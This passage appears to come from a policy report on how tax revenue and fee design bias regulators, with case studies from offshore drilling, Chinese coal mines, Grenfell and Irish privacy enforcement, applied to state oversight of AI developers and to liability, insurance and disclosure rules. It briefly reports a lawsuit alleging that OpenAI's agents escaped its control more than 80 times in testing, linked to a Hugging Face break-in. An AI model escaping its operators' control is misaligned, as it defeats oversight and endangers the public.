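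On 20 April 2010, a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out under the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. President Obama appointed a national commission to investigate. Its report, *Deep Water* (2011), put the immediate blame on management failures at BP, the rig's owner Transocean and the contractor Halliburton. It also concluded that the Minerals Management Service (MMS), the federal agency that regulated offshore drilling, had put revenue ahead of safety for years.

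The commission gave specific examples of weak oversight. Hours before the blowout, the crew misread a pressure test meant to show whether the well was sealed. No MMS rule required that test or explained how to do it. On the day BP submitted its procedure for temporarily closing the well, the MMS approved it. The agency had about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 facilities in the Gulf. Its budget had reached its lowest point in 1996, just as companies were moving into much deeper water. In some offices, employees' bonuses depended partly on meeting deadlines for leases and development approvals, an example of the multitask problem.

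The Interior Department's inspector general had found cruder conflicts. In 2008, he reported that about a third of the staff in an office that sold the government's share of oil and gas had accepted gifts from the industry. In 2010, he reported that inspectors in a Louisiana office had accepted meals and trips to sports events from companies, and that one had inspected a company's platforms while negotiating for a job there. Most of this happened before 2007, and it did not involve the BP well.

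Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the breakup of the MMS in May 2010. The Office of Natural Resources Revenue took over collecting revenue that October. A year later, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management took over leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement took over inspections and safety rules.

The inquiries leave little doubt that the MMS had a conflict of interest, but they can't show how many accidents that conflict caused, because there is no otherwise identical agency that collected no revenue to compare it with. The MMS was also short of money and expertise, and might have missed the same problems for that reason alone. Comparing accidents before and after the government split the agency doesn't settle the matter either, because at about the same time the government halted deepwater drilling for several months, tightened the rules and hired more inspectors.

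A comparison with Europe comes closest to measuring the effect. The commission reported that between 2004 and 2009, offshore workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in American waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. Britain had moved offshore safety out of its energy department after a 1988 platform fire killed 167 people, and Norway had separated its safety regulator from its resource agency in 2004. But both countries also required companies to show that their operations were safe, instead of relying mainly on detailed rules, so the lower death rate can't be credited to the separation alone.

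Splitting an agency doesn't guarantee that the safety part will work well. In 2016 GAO found that the new safety bureau still had long-standing weaknesses in investigations and enforcement.

### Designing the fee and the deadline

When a regulator charges fees, the danger depends on what triggers the payment. Suppose a regulator needs $100 million a year and receives 50 applications. A flat fee of $2 million per application raises that amount however many products it approves. If it charged $2.5 million only on approval, it would have to approve 40 of the 50 to cover its costs, and every further refusal would cost it $2.5 million, enough to employ perhaps ten reviewers. The FDA avoids this by charging for applications regardless of the result and by fixing its total revenue in advance. Companies that pay a flat fee can still influence the regulator if they can negotiate the next one.

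A review deadline is more dangerous when a project can go ahead by default once time runs out. The FDA can meet its deadline by rejecting an application. Offshore drilling law gave the MMS much less freedom to refuse, because it required the Interior Department to approve an exploration plan within 30 days unless it found that the plan would probably cause serious harm that no change could prevent. An overworked office with no time to look for such harm therefore had to approve the plan. The commission recommended giving the office more time. The US government's voluntary tests of frontier AI models, which can last up to 30 days, have a similar weakness, because the developer is free to release the model even if the testers haven't finished by then.

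Even a deadline that allows a refusal can damage a review if the regulator loses money by missing it. The regulator could protect reviewers by letting them extend the deadline for a specific, written safety concern without counting it as a missed deadline. It would need to publish how often reviewers use these extensions, since unlimited extensions would bring back the long waits of 1992.

Separating revenue from safety review works only if the person who settles disputes between them isn't also responsible for revenue. At the MMS, a single director was responsible for lease sales, royalties and safety. After the split, the head of the safety bureau still reported to an Interior Secretary who was also responsible for energy production. The commission had wanted a safety chief with a fixed term and more independence from the secretary, but Congress did not create the position. Safety reviewers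 also need enough funding. The MMS collected billions of dollars a year from oil companies but did not secure enough of it to pay for inspectors, whereas the FDA's fees directly fund the people who review drugs.

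## Do regions that earn money from AI restrain it less?

Regional authorities, like the federal government, can earn money from an industry they are supposed to control. A regional authority is a state, province, county or city government with some power over whether an activity goes ahead in its territory. California now collects billions of dollars a year in tax on technology shares, and smaller places hope to attract AI companies of their own. Strict rules could cost these governments some of that money.

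Most regional authorities can't approve or block a general-purpose model. No American state runs a safety review that a frontier model must pass before release, and when customers use a model over the internet, there is no local launch for a state to block. States can still pass safety laws and take companies to court, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware used their oversight of charities to impose safety terms on OpenAI. States also license drivers and doctors, so they can decide whether a driverless car may use the roads or whether software may prescribe drugs. Counties and cities issue permits for data centres, but if they refuse one, the company usually builds elsewhere and no model is stopped. Revenue from AI could therefore influence laws, lawsuits and licences, but seldom the release of a particular model.

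### Chinese coal mines under provincial control

The most detailed measurements come from coal mining. In March 1998 China's central government handed its large state mines to the provinces, along with their management, taxes and safety supervision. It took back safety supervision in February 2001. Jia and Nie (2011), in *Decentralization, Collusion and Coalmine Deaths*, used these two changes to study deaths in 22 provinces from 1995 to 2005.

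In one model of coal mining, a mine can work safely or, with the local government's permission, use a dangerous method that produces more coal. The local government keeps a share of the tax on the coal and may also take a bribe. If an accident happens and outsiders find out, the mine and the local government are both punished. A larger share of the tax makes local officials more willing to permit the dangerous method, while a greater chance of exposure makes them less willing.

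Over the whole period, an average of about 2.5 miners died per million tonnes of coal. The rate was 1.0 to 1.3 deaths higher while the provinces were in charge, an increase of about half the average. Most of these estimates are only weakly significant, and they compare different periods, so other changes in China between 1998 and 2000 may have contributed.

Jia and Nie's comparison between provinces is more convincing. Each province had a vice governor responsible for safety, and about 43% of these officials were born in the province they served. Jia and Nie expected natives to find it easier to make secret deals with mine managers, because such deals depend on trust. Before 1998, having a native in the post made no clear difference. Under provincial control, provinces with native safety officials had 4 to 5 more deaths per million tonnes than the others, when the average was 3.3. One province's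 very high death rate in a single year inflated that gap, but without it the gap was still between 2 and 3.6 in each of the three years. The gap largely disappeared after 2001.

The number of accidents didn't clearly rise in the same way, although accident records are incomplete. The published version of the study, *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths* (Jia and Nie, 2017), says only that decentralisation was "correlated" with more deaths.

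The second reform helps to separate the effect of revenue from the effect of power. In 2001 the provinces lost safety supervision but, as far as Jia and Nie describe it, kept the mines and their taxes. The death rate then fell, which we wouldn't expect if tax revenue alone had made the mines more dangerous. Provinces seem to have done more harm when they had both the revenue and the power to overlook danger. But after several disasters, the central government was also paying more attention to mine safety after 2001, so the return of supervision may not explain the whole decline.

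The study also can't separate the effect of a province's interest in tax from that of an official's interest in bribes. When a flood killed 81 miners in Nandan County in 2001, local officials helped the mine's owner hide the accident, and the head of the county had taken bribes worth about $410,000. There is no comparable evidence of bribery in the AI cases, so the size of the coal effect doesn't reliably predict how tax revenue would affect decisions in California.

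### English councils that competed for inspections

English councils had a smaller sum at stake, the fees for inspecting building work. In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, spread through combustible cladding and killed 72 people. The public inquiry into the fire examined building control, which checks whether building work meets national rules. Since the 1980s, builders in England have been able to choose either the local council's inspectors or an approved private firm for these checks.

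The inquiry concluded that private inspectors had a commercial incentive to win and keep clients, and that competing with them gave councils a similar conflict of interest. The Building Control Independent Panel (2026), which the government set up in response, found that commercial pressure discouraged both kinds of inspector from checking rigorously and acting against bad work. Councils also had sole responsibility for enforcing the rules. When a private inspection firm failed, its unfinished projects went back to the council, which might not have the staff to take them on.

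At Grenfell Tower, the council had a more direct conflict of interest than competition for fees. It owned the building, and its own building control department checked the refurbishment that added the cladding. The inquiry found that the department had not properly examined the design or the materials. It also blamed manufacturers for misleading buyers about how their products behaved in a fire. This is good evidence of how the checks failed in one building, but neither the inquiry nor the panel measured how many unsafe buildings competition had caused.

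Scotland could provide a comparison because it never let private inspectors compete with councils. The Scottish Government's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry recommendations* (2026) states that the conflicts found in England therefore don't arise there. That is true of conflicts caused by competition for fees, but a Scottish council can still own a building it inspects. Scotland also has its own fire rules, so comparing the number of dangerous buildings in the two countries wouldn't isolate the effect of competition.

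The panel wants England to eventually stop letting builders choose their regulator, though for now it would let them express a preference. A frontier model developer has less choice than an English builder because it can't pick which state's laws apply to its customers. But a company that wants to test driverless cars or medical software can start in whichever state has the easiest rules.

### What California earns from AI

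California taxes employees' shares as income when they vest. The Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the state legislature on its budget, explains that the employer withholds tax based on the share price that day, usually by selling some of the shares. If the share price doubles, so does the tax on those shares, even if the company hires nobody. Tax on stock pay at technology companies based in California made up 13% of the income tax that employers withheld in 2026, up from about 5% in 2021, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic IPO delivers US$1 billion income tax boost to California* (2026).

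The analyst's calculations include companies such as Apple, Google and Nvidia and rely on assumptions about how many of their employees live in California. The 13% therefore measures how much the state depends on technology shares in general. It does not include Anthropic's listing in November 2026, which brought in another $1 billion of income tax. That was half the $2 billion deficit projected for the financial year beginning in July 2027, but less than 0.5% of the state's $352 billion annual budget. Comparing the revenue with the deficit overstates its importance, because the deficit is a small difference between two very large sums.

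More of the extra revenue comes from investors than from employees. In May 2026 California raised its revenue forecast by $16.8 billion. It attributed $13.5 billion of that to capital gains, the profits people make when they sell shares or other assets, and only $2.2 billion to stock pay. Californians own shares in companies all over the world, so one developer's decision to wait six weeks would hardly affect this revenue.

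A general fall in AI shares would greatly affect California's budget. The state's Legislative Analyst's Office expects deficits of more than $30 billion a year if the market crashes in 2027, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *State analyst warns of devastating budget deficits in California* (2026). In its comments on the May budget, the office warned that a repeat of the dot-com crash could cost the state $100 billion in revenue (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026). A crash would hit California especially hard because its top 1% of earners pay nearly half of its personal income tax, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI stock gains boost California revenue by $11 billion*.

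California has already started to rely on the money. In January 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom's administration expected a deficit of $2.9 billion in the coming financial year and $22 billion in the next. The Spokesman-Review's *AI boom helps erase California's multibillion-dollar budget deficit* reports that the extra revenue had erased both projected deficits by May. Newsom's final budget used AI revenue to put off major healthcare cuts, especially for undocumented immigrants. CalMatters' *Becerra faces a $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms* (2026) notes that the cuts will take effect in 2027 unless his successor, Xavier Becerra, finds new money.

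Some people argue that this dependence is a reason for lighter regulation. Kaitlyn Harger, an economist at the tech-funded think tank Chamber of Progress, said that California's social safety net "depends on a healthy tech industry". The Los Angeles Times article *California’s growing dependence on AI tax revenue creates budget volatility* quotes her while discussing whether the state should avoid overregulating AI. Her argument serves her funders' interests, but some patients would also lose their health coverage if the revenue disappeared. However, it applies to rules that would seriously damage the industry, and many safety rules would cost the industry far less.

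California has much less to lose from a delayed release than the company does. In the original invented example, further review would avoid $3 billion of expected harm and cost the company $2 billion. Roughly one American in nine lives in California, so if the harm fell evenly across the country, Californians would bear about $0.33 billion of it. If the state taxed the company's $2 billion at 10%, the delay would cost it $0.2 billion in revenue. A state that considered only its residents' safety and its own tax receipts would therefore want the company to wait, even though the company would rather release the model.

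If a strict rule would make a company leave, the state could lose many years of tax. The fear of losing companies is probably a stronger reason for leniency than the cost of any one delay. California can reduce this pressure by saving more of its windfalls, because it can more easily do without money it hasn't committed to permanent services. In November 2026 voters approved a measure that lets the state put up to 20% of its general tax revenue into reserves, double the previous limit.

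### A veto, a law and a lawsuit

California has sometimes restrained AI developers on safety grounds and sometimes declined to. In September 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to take "reasonable care" to prevent severe harm, such as mass casualties. It would also have required them to be able to shut a model down and made them liable for some of the damage it caused. thezvi thought the bill less demanding than it sounds, because developers would mostly have had to write, publish and follow a safety policy.

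Explaining his veto of SB 1047, Newsom agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but wrote that regulation "must be based on empirical evidence and science", according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024). He objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large system. He also argued that covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, as Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports.

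Newsom's veto message also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and Michigan Public (2024) reported his concern that the bill could burden such companies. He did not mention tax revenue as a reason, and the message doesn't show how much the industry's jobs, inventions or taxes each mattered to him.

Newsom's objections to SB 1047 also support different changes to the bill. His argument that small models can be just as dangerous is a reason to cover more companies, while his concern that strict rules hold back innovation is a reason to require less of them. A year later, in September 2025, he signed SB 53, which also concentrates on the largest models. It relies mainly on disclosure and drops SB 1047's broader liability for harm, so he seems to have cared more about what the law required than about the size of the models it covered. SB 53 also followed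 a report by experts he had asked for advice, which is consistent with his request for evidence.

The companies' position had changed as well. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Brice (2024) reported that legislators had already softened it after industry objections, and that Anthropic neither explicitly supported nor opposed the final version. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. Because one of the leading developers wanted SB 53, Newsom took a smaller risk of driving the industry away by signing it.

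The lawsuit against OpenAI was a much more direct challenge to an important local company. On 16 November 2026 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. He called the break-in the predictable result of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) also reports that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic.

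Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had found, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the claims.

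The fines alone might not trouble OpenAI. California is asking for $2,500 per violation, and the complaint states that OpenAI reported losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000. The penalty could be far higher if the court counted every customer OpenAI misled. An order to change how OpenAI develops and tests models would probably matter more than either fine, and would come closer to stop authority than anything else a state has attempted against a frontier developer.

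Bonta's stated reason was that California values innovation but demands "innovation that follows the law" (AFP, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026). When he and 44 other attorneys general warned AI companies about harm to children in August 2025, he similarly said that protecting children and pursuing innovation "go hand in hand" (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Warns AI Companies*).

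Officials in states that earn much less from AI use almost the same words. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Dave Sunday, said that innovation "cannot come at the expense of public safety" when he joined a coalition demanding answers about the break-in (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026)). The coalition had 15 member states, according to City & State PA's *Sunday calls for transparency from OpenAI after unprecedented Hugging Face hack* (2026).

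Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June, more than five months before California, and asked for up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). But Florida's case was about ChatGPT's effects on its users, and the break-in that prompted California's suit had not yet happened. The dates therefore don't show that California sued later because it had more AI revenue to lose.

California's record counts against the simple theory that more revenue makes a state more lenient. Technology companies' stock pay supplied about 10% of withholding in both 2024, when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and 2025, when he signed SB 53. That share had risen to 13% by the year Bonta sued, and he sued even though OpenAI was preparing to sell shares, which could bring the state another windfall. But models also became more dangerous over those years, and California might have acted sooner or more strictly if it had earned nothing from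 them.

Different people also made the decisions. The governor proposes the budget and has to deal with a fall in revenue. The attorney general is elected separately, enforces the law and doesn't have to balance the state's budget. Revenue could affect a governor's choices but not an attorney general's, though one veto and one lawsuit aren't enough to test this.

### Places that want the companies to come

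A place with little AI revenue may be more eager to please a company than one that already has plenty. In December 2016 Uber began testing self-driving cars in San Francisco without the permit that California required. The permit cost $150 and would have required Uber to report crashes and each time a driver had to take over. When California revoked the registrations of Uber's 16 cars, the company moved them to Arizona. Governor Doug Ducey, who had already issued an order encouraging such tests, welcomed them "with open arms and wide open roads" and criticised California for too much regulation. He said he wanted to attract innovation and business.

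In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software did not correctly identify her or predict her path. The human operator was looking at a phone. Federal investigators put the immediate blame on the operator, criticised Uber's safety management, and listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as a contributing factor. Governor Doug Ducey suspended Uber's tests eight days after the death.

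Arizona's light rules probably brought Uber's cars to Tempe, but nobody knows whether a Californian permit would have prevented the crash. California's rules focused on permits, insurance and reports, and did not require the state to examine how well the software recognised pedestrians. Arizona's approach also had benefits. Waymo, Google's sister company, developed its driverless taxi service around Phoenix, and people there could use it years before most other Americans.

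California was willing to restrict a local company. In October 2023 it suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, which was based in San Francisco, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. The state said that Cruise had withheld information about the accident. Two months earlier, another state agency had let Cruise expand its paid service over the objections of San Francisco officials, who had no power to keep the cars off the city's streets.

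Utah relaxes its rules in stages. A state office can agree to suspend particular licensing requirements for a company testing an AI product if the company accepts conditions and submits reports. Utah first used such an agreement to let software renew prescriptions for common medicines. In October 2026 it let an AI from Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne from a short list of creams and other topical treatments, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). A doctor must approve each of the first 100 prescriptions before the patient receives it. Doctors review the next 400 decisions after the AI makes them, and then check a weekly sample.

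The stages limit how many patients an early mistake can reach, but 500 cases can't rule out rare errors. Even if doctors found no serious mistakes in them, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.6% of prescriptions. That may be acceptable for an acne cream but would be much too high for a drug that can stop the heart, so starting with mild treatments is an important part of the design. Utah's officials want to make care easier to get and to attract new companies, and neither aim requires them to protect existing tax revenue.

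Counties that host data centres have more revenue at stake and less influence over AI. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres, collects hundreds of millions of dollars a year from them. In March 2025 it still ended the rule that let developers build them in some areas without a vote by the county's elected board. Residents had complained about noise, power lines and the loss of land, which affect them every day. A model running in a data centre could harm people anywhere in the world, so this case doesn't show that a county would give up revenue to make AI safer.

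### Ireland's privacy regulator

Ireland's position in the European Union's single market is much like that of a state competing for companies within a country. Google, Meta, Apple and Microsoft have their European headquarters there, and ten companies, most of them foreign multinationals, typically pay more than half of its corporation tax. Under EU privacy law, the regulator in the country where a company has its main European base leads its supervision. Ireland's Data Protection Commission therefore oversees many of the companies whose taxes help fund the Irish budget.

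The commission has still delayed several of their AI products. In June 2023 Google postponed the European launch of its chatbot Bard after the commission complained that it hadn't received enough information about privacy. Bard arrived about a month later, with some changes. In June 2024 Meta paused its plan to train AI on Europeans' public posts at the commission's request, and began the training only in May 2025. In August 2024 the commission went to court over the use of posts on X to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop using the disputed data.

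These delays lasted between a month and almost a year, so some were longer than those AI companies have imposed on themselves for safety. But they concerned personal data, and the commission was not judging whether a model could help with hacking or escape its developer's control.

Critics have long accused the commission of being too lenient, and some of its draft decisions support that criticism. In December 2020 it proposed to fine Meta's WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million. Regulators in other countries objected, and in 2021 the EU's board of privacy regulators issued a binding decision that led to a fine of €225 million. In another case, the commission proposed to order Meta to stop sending Europeans' data to the United States but not to fine it, because it considered the order sufficient and a fine disproportionate. In 2023 the board made the commission impose a fine, which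 came to €1.2 billion.

A legal disagreement could explain these differences just as well as concern for Irish revenue. The fines go to the Irish state, so a regulator that cared only about immediate income would have wanted larger ones. Ireland's wider tax policy suggests that its government thinks about the longer term. The government spent years in court arguing that Apple did not owe it €13 billion in back taxes, partly to defend Ireland's reputation for predictable rules, and lost in 2024.

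Italy is a useful comparison because it relies much less on these companies. Its privacy regulator temporarily blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, when OpenAI had no European headquarters and any national regulator could act. No other EU country followed with a ban, including many that relied on these companies no more than Italy did. Revenue therefore doesn't explain all the differences between regulators. In Ireland, the commission is legally independent of ministers, and other countries can overrule it if it is too lenient. Chinese provinces faced no such check on their mines between 1998 and 2000.

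### Separating revenue from other explanations

Each of these decisions has explanations that do not involve tax. The table lists what a researcher would expect to see if one of them were the main cause.

| Explanation | Expected pattern | Useful data |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Governments become more lenient after a windfall, especially the officials who write budgets | Tax receipts from AI companies and their staff, by region and year |
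| Ideology | Officials with similar views act alike, whatever their region earns | Votes, vetoes and lawsuits by party |
| Lobbying | Bills weaken after meetings or donations, even where the company pays little tax | Lobbying records and successive drafts of bills |
| Voters | Officials follow local opinion | Regular polls that ask the same questions in every region |
| Legal limits | Regions with the same powers make similar decisions | Differences in state law, and court rulings that change them |

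Ideology explains some cases better than others. Ducey campaigned for light regulation in general, so he might have welcomed Uber even without the prospect of new business. But Republican Florida and Democratic California both sued OpenAI, and California's Democratic legislature passed SB 1047, which its Democratic governor vetoed. Lobbying may have weakened the bill, since legislators amended it after companies objected, but the governor vetoed even the amended version. Legal limits clearly matter in San Francisco and Ireland, where another authority could overrule the local one.

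The effects of lobbying and revenue are especially hard to separate because the two often grow together. A company whose share price doubles generates more tax revenue and can afford more lobbyists, and its employees can give more to candidates. Researchers could help distinguish the two effects by studying companies that employ many people in a region but spend little on politics there, or companies that lobby heavily in states where they have no staff.

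Anthropic's listing could be a better test than a simple comparison of rich and poor states. It suddenly increased California's revenue, brought New York City about $60 million and gave most other places little or nothing. The listing did not make Anthropic's models any more dangerous. Researchers could compare how legislators in each state voted on similar AI bills before and after the listing, adjusting for party and local opinion. They would also need to allow for the new wealth of Anthropic's employees, many of whom could become political donors.

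A change in federal law could provide another test. If Congress took AI safety regulation away from the states, California would lose the power to supervise developers but keep the tax revenue, much as Chinese provinces did with coal in 2001. Researchers could then check whether federal regulators treated Californian companies more strictly than the state had.

Either study would need to include decisions not to act. Laws and lawsuits are public, but an attorney general who quietly closes an investigation usually leaves no public record, and a bill that its sponsor abandons may never reach a vote. If revenue makes officials more cautious about challenging AI companies, much of its effect could be in those cases. Researchers could find some of them through state archives and requests for official correspondence, along with any budget forecasts officials had when they decided.

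## Which outside rules change the price of waiting?

A government can order an AI company to wait, or it can change what the company gains or loses by waiting. Under the waiting rule, a company that considers only its own finances delays a release when its share of the expected harm avoided, s × Δp × H, exceeds its cost of delay, C. Courts can raise s, the share the company pays. Insurers can charge for the risk in advance, and disclosure laws can make a rushed review easier to detect. A mandatory waiting period for all developers lowers C because rivals have to wait too.

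### Liability and the limits of a company's assets

David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, argued in September 2026 that AI companies could slow down without new regulation and that they already face heavy product liability if their models enable a damaging cyberattack (reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, 2026). If courts made a company pay for all the harm it caused, s would rise to 1. In the original invented example, more review avoids $3 billion of expected harm and costs the company $2 billion, so a fully liable company would wait.

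But no court can collect more than a company has. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this limit in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem. A company with assets A can lose at most A, so it ignores any harm above that amount. Even with full liability, it waits only if

Δp × (the smaller of H and A) > C

Suppose the company in the example has assets of $50 billion and faces strict liability, so it must pay for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Waiting lowers the chance of a $100 billion disaster by three percentage points, but the company can't lose more than its assets, so it counts only 3% × $50 billion, or $1.5 billion. That is less than the $2 billion cost of delay, so the company releases the model. If the possible harm were $1 trillion, waiting would avoid $30 billion of expected harm, but the company would still count only $1.5 billion.

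A negligence rule, under which a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, can work better here. If a court would treat the extra review as reasonable care, releasing early carries a 5% chance of losing $50 billion, an expected loss of $2.5 billion. Waiting costs $2 billion and removes the liability, so the company waits. Amodei favours liability based on fault, even for companies that have complied with AI legislation, and thezvi quotes the passage with approval. But the courts would have to judge how much testing was reasonable in an industry with few settled standards. If they set the standard too low, a company could release early and owe nothing.

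Anthropic has about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could in principle pay for a $100 billion disaster. A smaller developer couldn't, and a large enough disaster would cost more than any company's assets.

Victims also have to prove what caused their losses. A hospital may not know which model its attacker used, or the attacker may have used several. If victims could prove their case only half the time, even a company with unlimited assets would expect to pay only $1.5 billion under strict liability. That is less than the cost of waiting, so the company would release. Slow courts have a similar effect. A company that discounts future losses at 10% a year would treat a $3 billion expected loss five years away as about $1.9 billion today, which is also less than the cost of waiting. Courts can reduce this effect by adding interest to the damages.

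California's lawsuit against OpenAI avoids some of these difficulties. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General argues that governments, businesses and the public shouldn't bear the cost of protecting themselves from unsafe AI experiments. If the court orders safer practices, the state won't have to wait for a worse accident and put a price on it. Making OpenAI give up its profits from risky practices would change the other side of the waiting rule, because a company has less to lose by waiting if it can't keep what it earned by hurrying.

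Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) favors full civil liability for negligent releases and strict containment of tests over a global agreement on the pace of AI. This approach works well for accidents like the Hugging Face break-in, where the victim could identify the company responsible and that company could afford to pay, but less well for a disaster that bankrupts the developer.

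### Turning a future loss into a present bill

An insurer that had to cover a disaster would charge more for a risky release, and the company would have to pay that premium immediately. In the invented example, an insurer covering the full $100 billion would have to charge at least $5 billion for an early release and $2 billion for a release after further review. The $3 billion saving is more than the cost of delay, so the company would wait.

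The company with $50 billion of assets wouldn't buy this policy voluntarily. Its own expected loss from an early release is only $2.5 billion, so a $5 billion premium would mostly protect other people. Insurance can solve the judgment-proof problem only if the law makes companies buy enough of it.

Insurance can also make companies less careful because somebody else pays for their mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. An insurer can make the company pay part of each loss, base the premium on the company's own risk, inspect its work, or refuse cover until it improves.

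Trout finds that insurers' potential is greatest for catastrophes that harm people other than customers, since the market gives companies little reason to prevent them and people tend to misjudge rare events. Whether insurers realise that potential depends on the kind of risk, the client, the insurer and the structure of the market. Insurers have sometimes charged too little to win business, or encouraged clients to tick boxes and hide information.

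Trout therefore recommends a narrow legal requirement that developers insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialised mutual, an insurer owned by the companies it covers. Under a mutual, each developer would have a financial reason to want the others inspected. He would bar pure captives, insurers owned by the single company they insure, because the risk would stay with that company. He doesn't expect such a market to develop without government intervention. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and so has an interest in the subject, although that company didn't fund the research.

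Anthropic's prospectus supports him on that point. The company warned that the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Anthropic's insurance hadn't fully covered its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Insurers have meanwhile been excluding AI risks from ordinary policies. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in 49 American states by mid-2026.

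OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, according to *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, although one person familiar with the policy put the figure much lower. With a $300 million limit, the extra review in the example would reduce the insurer's expected payout by at most $9 million. A premium saving of that size would not justify a delay that costs $2 billion.

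According to National Law Review, insurers also excluded cyberattacks from ordinary policies before a specialised market developed. A similar market could develop for common, moderate AI losses. Catastrophes are harder to insure because one faulty model could produce claims from thousands of clients at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said insurers can't afford that kind of loss.

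### Disclosure duties and fines

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and release a safety report by the time they release each new model. Gemini 2.5 Pro's report came weeks after the model launched, and a similar delay would now risk a fine. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

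New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements but allows only 72 hours for incident reports. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the removal of that prohibition and reduced the fines to a tenth of those amounts.

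The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking them.

The table compares the maximum fines with Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, about $1.3 billion a week. The European fine depends on the previous year's worldwide revenue. Anthropic's was $4.6 billion in 2025, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*.

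| Law | Maximum fine | For Anthropic | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | $3 million | 23 minutes |
| EU AI Act | 3% of annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $138 million | 18 hours |

Basing the fine on last year's revenue favours a company growing this fast. The Commission could fine Anthropic more than $1 billion in 2027. It can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model in Europe, which could cost far more than the fine. None of the three laws requires a developer to get government approval before a release.

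The American fines are too small to make a company give up $2 billion, so these laws have to work mainly through the information they produce. Customers, investors and courts can punish a company much more heavily once they know it skipped a test, and an attorney general can sue a company that publishes a false account of its reviews.

SB 53 also forbids companies to retaliate against employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks when they report a serious danger, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for such reports. Other staff at a Californian developer may have to rely on more general whistleblower laws. In the EU, whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. These rules should make a hurried review harder to hide, but they don't protect a safety evaluator from losing money when a warning lowers the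 share price.

SB 53 lets a company write the framework it must follow, so the company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its main safety policy, and worries that legally required risk reports would be easy to game. Regulators may also struggle to get the facts. California accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

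### A waiting period for everyone

Part of a company's cost of delay comes from rivals that don't wait. Suppose competitors would take $1.5 billion of the $2 billion that the company in the invented example loses by waiting. If they had to wait too, the delay would cost the company $0.5 billion. That is less than the $0.6 billion of harm it counts when it bears 20% of the total, so it would choose to wait without any increase in liability. The calculation assumes that rivals are also about to release. If each company waits after finishing its own model, the first to finish still keeps its lead.

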